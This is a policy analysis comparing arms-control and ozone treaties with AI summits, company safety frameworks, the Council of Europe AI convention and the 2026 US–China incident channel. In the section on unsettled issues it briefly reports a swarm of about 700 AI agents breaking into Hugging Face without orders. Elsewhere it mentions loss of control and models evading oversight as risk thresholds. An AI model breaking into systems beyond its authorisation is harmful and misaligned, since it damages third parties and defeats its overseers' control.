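The United States and the Soviet Union signed two linked agreements in 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defenses indefinitely. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller limit.

The freeze covered something satellites could count, but it did not cover warheads, and Boyer points out that the United States was already developing missiles that carried several. A country with 1,000 missiles could replace the single warhead on each with three and have 3,000 warheads without breaking the freeze. A limit on training compute has the same weakness, because training methods keep improving and developers can build more capable models with the same compute.

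The freeze's five-year term was supposed to encourage both sides to finish a better agreement, and American negotiators had warned that failure to do so would be grounds for leaving the missile defense treaty. But when the freeze expired in October 1977 without a successor, both governments announced that they would keep observing the old limits, and the United States did not carry out its threat. This restraint was sensible, because a sudden end to the limits could have made the arms race worse, but it also meant that neither side faced a penalty for missing the deadline. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979, but it never entered into force.

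An end date therefore puts pressure on governments only if they are willing to let the first deal lapse, and that willingness is less believable the more useful the deal is.

### How the Montreal Protocol turned cuts into phase-outs

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best example of a partial agreement that grew. It first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Its members tightened the limits twice in five years.

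| Agreed in | Five original CFCs | Three original halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut by half by the late 1990s | Freeze at 1986 levels |
| London, 1990 | Phase out by 2000 | Phase out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase out by 1996 | Phase out by 1994 |

These dates apply to developed countries. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply, and the 1992 phase-outs allowed some exceptions for essential uses.

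Stating a larger goal was not enough to achieve it. The preamble in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* names the elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals as the ultimate objective, but the preamble to the Partial Test Ban Treaty also called for an end to all nuclear tests. Unlike the test ban treaty, the Montreal Protocol added a practical way to reach its goal.

Members of the Montreal Protocol review its limits against new scientific evidence at least every four years. They can then use a procedure called adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every member without ratification, even those that voted against it. The United Nations told governments that the adjustments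 adopted in 1997 would take effect six months after its notice.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments gave up their veto over how fast they would eliminate the chemicals already on the list. They kept control over accepting new ones, because adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the WTO's consensus rule, a single objector could have blocked each faster schedule or demanded something in return.

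The protocol also put economic pressure on countries that stayed out. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force. A later amendment banned exports to them from 1993. Non-members could avoid these bans by showing that they were following the rules, so the aim was to change their behavior, whether or not they joined.

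Poorer countries still worried about the expense. In 1990, members created a Multilateral Fund, paid for by developed countries, to cover the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes the fund as a response to developing countries' reluctance to ratify. Donors planned to spend $160 million in the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

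Suppose that switching chemicals costs a country 4, and that it benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins. If the trade bans cost it 3 when it stays out, it is still 1 better off outside. A grant of 2 for joining makes it 1 better off inside. The fund works like the side payment in the two-issue example. China and India did well by holding out, as the leverage argument predicts, but after the 1987 agreement the early members could still offer money and access to their markets to persuade others to join.

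Some of the later tightening would probably have happened without the first agreement. In 1988, scientists firmly linked CFCs to the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. But the planned cuts had already given chemical companies a reason to invest in substitutes, because they knew that demand for them would grow. Once companies had substitutes to sell, a faster phase-out could even help them. The protocol also let governments act on the new evidence without negotiating a new treaty.

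AI companies would not have the same reason to welcome tighter limits. A refrigerator works well with another coolant, but a developer that gives up a more capable model may have nothing equally valuable to sell. Trade measures might still work, since a country that cannot buy advanced chips has a strong reason to join. A government with its own chip industry would be harder to persuade.

### Waiting for incentives to change

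Leicht would draw a different lesson from these treaties. He argues that governments sign serious agreements when their interests change, and that careful advance proposals do little to bring this about. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A costly naval arms race continued for years after the First World War, although everyone could see the case for stopping it, and paused only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

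Leicht expects AI agreements to come about in the same way, as narrow responses to a crisis such as a major cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. He advises experts to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders can use when a crisis comes, and to spend less effort designing comprehensive institutions in advance. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on after he wrote fits his forecast of narrow deals between great powers.

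If he is right, a first deal is unlikely to block a comprehensive accord, because no such accord is possible until interests change. It is also unlikely to create much momentum. The later history of the naval treaty partly supports this. The treaty limited battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build more cruisers. In 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers too, which suggests that a partial deal can lead to a wider one. But Japan's leaders came to want a larger navy, and the limits had lapsed by the end of 1936.

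This argument leaves out the value of preparing before political conditions change, which the test ban shows. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed the incentives in both Washington and Moscow, and negotiators agreed on the partial ban the following July after less than two weeks of talks. They moved quickly partly because the United States and Britain had already proposed a similar ban in August 1962. Negotiators could not use the same opportunity to agree on a full ban because the dispute over inspections was still unresolved. Sir Michael Wright, who had negotiated for Britain, concluded in Delcoigne's collection that "the soil should be ready tilled" for when political conditions eventually change.

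Leicht also wants proposals ready for a crisis, but experts can't prepare them alone. Governments had to negotiate for years to find out which inspections each would accept. An early AI agreement could start that work, which would help even if the agreement created no political pressure for a larger one.

Agreements can also change incentives. The Montreal Protocol gave companies a market for substitutes and made it expensive for countries to stay out, so its members did not have to rely only on outside events to build support. Preparation still does not guarantee success, as Carter found. But waiting for a crisis is much riskier with AI than it was with battleships. The naval powers lost money while they waited, and could scrap the extra ships afterwards. If the first crisis is a loss of control over an AI system, governments may not be able to negotiate after it.

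## AI summit pledges, company commitments and the first AI treaty

Governments took their first steps on AI safety in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. They have since held three more summits, obtained written safety promises from companies and concluded a treaty. These agreements are recent, but they already offer some evidence of whether limited agreements on AI lead to broader ones.

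### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They promised to study these risks together, develop safety policies at home and meet again in 2024. The declaration did not require any government to restrict AI, but the two leading AI powers had accepted a common description of the problem.

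At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out common thresholds at which the risk from an AI system would count as severe. A system might cross one by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, or by evading human oversight, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). A comprehensive accord would need such thresholds, so this was a firmer promise than any made at Bletchley. But China attended the ministers' meeting without joining the agreement. Brazil, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, is also not among the signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

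The governments had no common thresholds to present when they met again in Paris in February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and built it around innovation and investment. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes how participants hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

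About 60 countries, including China, signed a final statement with little on frontier risks. The United States had reportedly insisted that the text leave out existential risk, but still refused to sign. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement did not address the harder questions about national security.

Both governments did endorse the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The declaration covers access to computing, skills, science and energy use, and every initiative in it is voluntary. In the paragraph on security, governments recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of technical tools. The word "frontier" does not appear. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) quotes the White House official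 Michael Kratsios as saying in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

| Summit | Governments endorsing | US and China | Promises on frontier safety | Compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 and the EU | Both | Joint study of catastrophic risks | – |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 and the EU | US only | Common thresholds for severe risk | Firmer |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | China only | Almost none | Much weaker |
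| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 and the EU | Both | Voluntary sharing of tools | About as weak |

Endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while promises on frontier risk almost disappeared. A declaration that has 90 signatories but imposes no duties might weaken demand for regulation, as industry-wide voluntary programs did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. But the retreat from those promises had other causes. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes it to a new US administration and a wider shift in governments' priorities toward speeding up AI. Vance and Kratsios objected to regulation as such, and did not argue that Bletchley had already dealt with the risks.

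Participants at Bletchley also set up an expert panel to write the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on AI risks that later negotiators can use. Discussion of the report took place in a back room at the Paris summit, but the panel went on to publish a second edition in February 2026.

Geneva will host the next summit on June 21–22, 2027. When Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced this in New Delhi, he said the meeting would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Six months later, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gave the priorities as prosperity and the trustworthy, safe use of AI, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The organisers have deliberately left room for new developments, so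 they could still take up rules for frontier AI.

They would have to overcome American opposition to global rules, which Trump repeated in Shenzhen in November 2026. He also said there that superintelligence had harmful elements that need careful management, and EconoTimes adds that, according to China's account of his meeting with Xi, he called for cooperation on the subject. The United States therefore seems to object more to rules made by a large group of countries than to any agreement with China.

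### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly, where every country has a seat, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses of AI. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. Governments do not negotiate binding rules at the Dialogue, but the Assembly asked its co-chairs to summarise each discussion. The first Dialogue was set for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

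In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and either could have blocked the appointments under a consensus rule like the WTO's. But majority voting helps only with measures that do not need the objectors' cooperation, and the Assembly cannot make the United States limit its own developers.

The panel could still make a later accord easier. Many governments have no AI safety institute, and they may trust a UN assessment more than one from a country with large AI companies. Regular scientific reviews helped members of the Montreal Protocol tighten its limits, but they had already agreed on a procedure for acting on the results.

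### How a company pledge entered the law

The best evidence of momentum is a set of promises made in Seoul by 16 companies, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, explaining how they measured the risks of their frontier models and which risks they considered intolerable. According to the UK Government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. The law firm Freshfields lists further promises to assign enough resources to internal oversight and to be open about how they carried out the commitments. Each company chose its own thresholds, though it was supposed to consult its government and others.

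Regulators now ask for much the same document. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, as one way to comply. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which applies to large companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York passed a similar law that December.

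| Duty | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set risk thresholds | Yes, the company's own | Yes, the company's own | Yes, the company's own |
| Stop if the risk is unacceptable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents to officials | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

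The texts are similar enough to suggest a common origin, but the promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 came too late to be it. Anthropic published the first framework of this type in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, the same month that EU legislators agreed on the AI Act's duties for powerful models. In February 2024, a California state senator introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols.

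The Seoul summit probably helped by making the frameworks normal. A few leading developers had written one before the summit, and by late 2025 twelve companies had, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The AI Act states its duties in general terms, so the drafters of the Code needed a practical way for companies to meet them, and most of the companies they had to persuade already had a framework. In SB 53, the California legislature similarly found that major developers had already adopted frameworks as good practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

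This is the kind of momentum Seoul's organisers could hope for, because a duty is much easier to put into law once most of an industry has accepted it. Without the summit, Europe would still have regulated powerful models and California would probably have tried to, but companies would have had more reason to call the frameworks untested or unreasonable.

California's SB 53 is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one important respect, because it does not bar companies from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have done so, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. There is little sign that the companies' voluntary frameworks led to the veto by satisfying the demand for a stricter law. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models without considering how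 risky their uses were, and many companies had lobbied against it. The frameworks may still have made SB 53 an attractive compromise.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes it harder to break a promise secretly, but it lets a company openly replace a strict promise with a weaker one.

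The Seoul pledge had signatories from North America, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, but it has become law only in the EU and a few American states. That gives China no reason to accept the same duties. However, the largest American developers are gaining experience with these laws, and they may object less to an international version that also binds their rivals.

### How well companies kept their promises

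Companies have a mixed record of keeping these promises. Four more had joined the original sixteen by February 2025, when the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated. Twelve of the twenty companies (60%) have published frameworks, but none of the three Chinese signatories has. Some companies published late, including xAI, which had only a draft by the Paris summit and finished its framework that August.

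The frameworks leave out a lot. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The paper also found that companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without such a threshold, the promise companies made in Seoul to stop means little, because nobody can tell when a company should have stopped.

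An assessment of earlier promises gave higher marks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what 16 companies had disclosed about commitments they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some companies may have had better security than they disclosed, so that figure partly reflects how much they chose to reveal. The two studies are not directly comparable, since one judges the quality of the frameworks and the other judges whether companies showed that they had kept their commitments.

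Some companies have since weakened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping on its own.

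Both companies were describing a collective action problem. A developer that stops alone loses its position without preventing the risk, because others continue. This is a good argument for a binding rule that covers all developers. A voluntary pledge that fails can still help a later accord, because governments learn from it which promises companies will not keep without outside enforcement. But it helps only if governments act on that lesson, and at New Delhi they did not ask for stronger promises. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI instead signed commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

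### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe's AI convention will be legally binding, unlike the summit declarations. Governments that join must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

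The Council of Europe (2024) text also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Developers' most capable models are often unreleased, so this exemption could cover many of the systems that a comprehensive accord would need to regulate.

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each government must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that these measures can be voluntary. Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe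 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Early drafts of the treaty were stricter. The June 2022 draft covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It also gave people specific rights, such as access to records and human review of a decision. Stoyanova found that negotiators removed direct regulation of companies and most of these rights in the July 2023 draft.

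Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, attributes the choice over private companies to the United States and its non-European allies, and thinks the United States might otherwise have left the talks. The negotiators met in private, and Stoyanova warns that it is hard to document what any one government achieved. Javadi's account is still plausible, because the Biden administration had applied its own AI order mainly to federal agencies.

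The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. By late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU that May. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more, including three from members. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

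If European governments weakened the treaty to keep the United States in, they have gained little from doing so. Without the United States, they might have reached a stricter agreement, closer to the 2022 draft. But that agreement would not have bound the main frontier developers either, and the EU regulates companies through the AI Act anyway. The concessions reduced protection somewhat in countries outside the EU, but they probably did not prevent a stronger accord on frontier AI.

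A larger danger is that later negotiators will treat the convention's exemptions as normal. The AI Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses, as well as research before a product reaches the market, and the UN panel and dialogue leave out military AI. These similarities do not show that anyone copied the convention. EU legislators negotiated their exclusions at the same time as the convention, and the European Commission had already proposed one for military AI in 2021. Governments tend to protect their security agencies from outside rules, whether or not an earlier treaty has done so.

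Not every AI law exempts unreleased systems. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California could require this because it did not need another government's consent. An international accord would also have to overcome the security exemption, since the United States and China could describe almost any frontier model as important to national security.

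### A limit agreed among the labs

In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that, as a first step, AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems could exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards for the next level. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal goes further than the Seoul commitments because companies would share the same limit.

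OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, where the model gave the *i*th word a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each word a probability of 1/4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. The measure is attractive because anyone with the model's probabilities and an agreed text can calculate it.

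Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This method could make a model far better at writing software or planning attacks without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

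The SALT I freeze, which did not cover warheads, had the same weakness. A limit based on several measures would be harder to evade but also harder for companies to agree on. Kaplan's publication of the figures is still useful, because negotiators would need comparable data from every developer to set any shared limit.

A pact among companies would face problems that a treaty would not. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law unless governments give permission. Chinese developers, and American ones that distrust OpenAI, could stay out and catch up. Companies have also abandoned earlier promises when they feared falling behind. These problems give a pact's members reason to want government backing, which would build momentum toward a comprehensive accord. But a pact joined by every leading company could persuade the public that no law is necessary.

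### Small steps or a framework

Supporters of small steps favor different ones. Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, written in about 2024 by a former South Korean representative at UN talks on cybersecurity, recommends adding AI provisions to existing rules for particular industries. The UN began discussing cybersecurity in 1998, but governments did not agree that international law applies to it until 2015. The talks later split in two, with the United States and Russia backing rival formats. By contrast, a UN body on vehicle standards took up cybersecurity for cars in 2018 and adopted a regulation in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon applied the regulation, which later expanded to cover motorcycles and scooters.

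Vehicle rules give manufacturers abroad a reason to comply, because a carmaker that fails to meet them cannot sell new models in countries that require them. Many AI limits lack this advantage. Separate rules for cars, hospitals and banks could make AI safer in each sector. The larger problem is that none of them would govern the training of a general-purpose model, so a government could adopt them all and still have no protection against a developer losing control of its system.

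In a RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh proposes a narrow step that deals directly with frontier models. He argues that security risks need their own process, separate from discussions about jobs, inclusion and development, because combining them would produce weak compromises and set their supporters against each other. A narrow process would also be easier for the United States to accept, because it would not require broad regulation of the economy. China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal group, so they could begin by making models harder for such groups to misuse.

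The summits since Bletchley support the argument for separation. As hosts added subjects, the number of signatories grew, but governments endorsed a voluntary initiative on each subject instead of trading concessions on safety for concessions on development. A long agenda creates leverage only when the items on it are worth something, as textiles and patents were in the Uruguay Round.

*Beyond a piecemeal approach* argues for a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and procedures and later add specific obligations in protocols. Treaties on isolated issues usually have no process for follow-up, and they can leave gaps between them. The proposed convention would have a wide scope and impose specific duties immediately wherever states already agree. This would avoid the main weakness of the Council of Europe's convention, which has a wide scope and provides for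 follow-up but contains few specific duties. Its drafters chose general principles partly because they thought more states would accept them. The convention has one ratification after two years, so it is hard to say that this has worked.

Javadi also wants a binding treaty, but would accept one with fewer members at first. A UN treaty that covered companies and national security might end up like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. But a smaller group that left out the United States or China would have the same weakness, unless its members could offer or withhold something that would later persuade the missing countries to join.

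Leicht doubts that most countries have this kind of leverage. He told Perrigo in New Delhi that frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and China, so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with everyone else. Parmelin, who urged smaller nations to organise, is more hopeful. The AI Act shows one way they could gain some influence, because it applies to any developer that sells in the European market, wherever it trains its models. A group of countries that together made up a large enough market could demand the same safety framework from every developer. But they could not stop a company or government from training a dangerous model and keeping it for its own use.

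## The US–China incident channel and the chip controls left out of it

Since 2024, the United States and China have agreed on two statements about human control of military decisions, a series of talks, and a way to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have not negotiated over chip export controls, the American AI policy that China most wants to change.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The 2024 Lima statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons followed a first US–China dialogue in Geneva that May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage specific risks. China seemed to treat the talks more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks. Asia Society blames the channel's collapse after the change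 of US president mainly on its staffing.

President Trump and President Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, which China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). They began on September 20, about 18 weeks after the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue was part of the two countries' existing trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the discussion of AI, were therefore also negotiating tariffs.

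At that meeting, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

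Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. The White House published the American announcement as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese one. The two are nearly identical, each describing a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

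On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Trump and Xi nonetheless met again in Shenzhen three days later, and the next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI.

The public details of that understanding come from the American side. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military action.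 In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### What the two governments have not settled

The September announcements do not define an incident, name the officials who would send and receive warnings, or set a deadline for answering them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why the definition matters. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the platform without orders from any government. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing would have urgently wanted to know whether the US government was responsible. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International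 Security and Strategy warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like deliberate escalation. It is unclear whether the channel would also cover an attack like the real one, which had no Chinese victim but showed what the agents could do.

Staffing matters because previous lines of communication have failed when needed. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The problem could be worse with AI because a company will usually know about an incident before its government does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. A government can pass on only what its developers tell it, and a warning that takes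 three days to travel from a laboratory to the Treasury may arrive after the crisis.

The two governments also gave different timing for the next dialogue session. The White House said "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026". On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

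It remains unclear whether officials held that session. Neither the Chinese account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions one. Each government could count the leaders' conversation about AI as the promised exchange, but an hour-long summit that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran left little time to compare testing methods.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as issues for that meeting, but does not list an AI agreement.

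### What each side can still trade

American officials want information about threats from Chinese laboratories, and they want Chinese companies to stop distillation, the training of a model on the output of a rival's model. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in "malicious campaigns". China denied the accusation. China has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in Washington.

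| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Wants from the other | Incident warnings, threat information, an end to distillation, powerful models kept from non-state groups | Incident warnings, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, a stable relationship |
| Has agreed to | Dialogue, incident channel | Dialogue, incident channel |
| Could still offer | Chip and equipment licenses, access to rented computing power, lower tariffs | Action against distillation, limits on releasing powerful models, rare earth exports, lower tariffs |

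The incident channel used up almost none of either side's bargaining leverage. Each side gives warnings in return for receiving them, and neither conceded anything the other had been demanding. It is harder to tell whether keeping chip controls out of the talks made a later exchange of concessions less likely.

Suppose that China would gain 5 from looser chip controls and the United States would lose 4, while the United States would gain 6 from a verified limit on frontier training and China would lose 3. Neither government would accept its loss alone, but each would gain 2 overall if they agreed to both measures. Nothing else the United States could offer on AI seems to matter as much to China. China might also reject a limit on training compute as long as the chip controls remain, because the limit would be a second way of holding Chinese developers behind American ones. At the UN Security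 Council in September, Pakistan, a member of China's new AI cooperation organization, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology."

In 2026, however, the American government was not seeking a limit. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is." If a limit is worth nothing to the US government, the exchange leaves it worse off by 4. Even a president who wanted a limit might hesitate, since more chips would help China train stronger models if it broke the agreement. If that danger reduced the value of the limit from 6 to 3.5, the United States would again be worse off.

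The events of November also support separation. If the governments had made the channel conditional on chip policy, the tightening on November 16 would have given China a reason to abandon the channel. Chip policy is also unsettled within the United States, where Bessent had to play down his differences with the commerce secretary over it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping any talks on export controls separate so that this kind of dialogue can work. It also recommends postponing limits on releasing models until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

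The events of November are only weak evidence for this view. Both leaders wanted a friendly summit for other reasons, including farm sales and the trade truce, and might have kept the channel even if they had linked it to chip controls. If officials skipped the dialogue session, keeping the two issues separate also protected the channel less than it appears to have.

Leaving chips out seems to have been the right choice in September, because no larger exchange was available and a quarrel over chips could have prevented the small one. But the United States can't assume the controls will stay as valuable. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under license, while it builds its own industry. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. The low orders could also be a bargaining tactic, since a buyer that wants better chips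 has reason not to seem eager for the H200.

If the value to China of access to American chips falls by 20% a year, it drops from 5 to 4, then 3.2, then 2.6. By the third year it is less than the 3 that China would lose by accepting a limit. Tightening the controls may make China willing to concede more for access today but also give it more reason to replace American chips. Suppose the November restrictions raised the value of renewed access to 7, but that value now falls by 35% a year. After two years it is just under 3, so the chance of an exchange disappears a year earlier.

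Keeping chip controls off the AI agenda does not guarantee that the United States can still offer to relax them in a later AI accord. The officials who discuss AI with China also discuss soybeans and rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, whose supply China has restricted. They could relax the controls in return for larger soybean purchases or more rare earths and get no promise on AI safety. Congress might also write the controls into law, which would prevent a president from offering to lift them.

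### From nuclear weapons to "major military actions"

If the Shenzhen understanding went further than the Lima statement, that would be the best sign of momentum. It covers more, since nuclear use is presumably a major military action and so are many conventional attacks, but the duty sounds weaker. In Lima the presidents spoke of human *control* over a decision, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a list of 100 machine-chosen targets is involved in the decision but has very little control over it.

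The scope is also uncertain. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone choosing a truck to hit, but the second might not. The second might also exclude a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, if neither side counts it as a military action.

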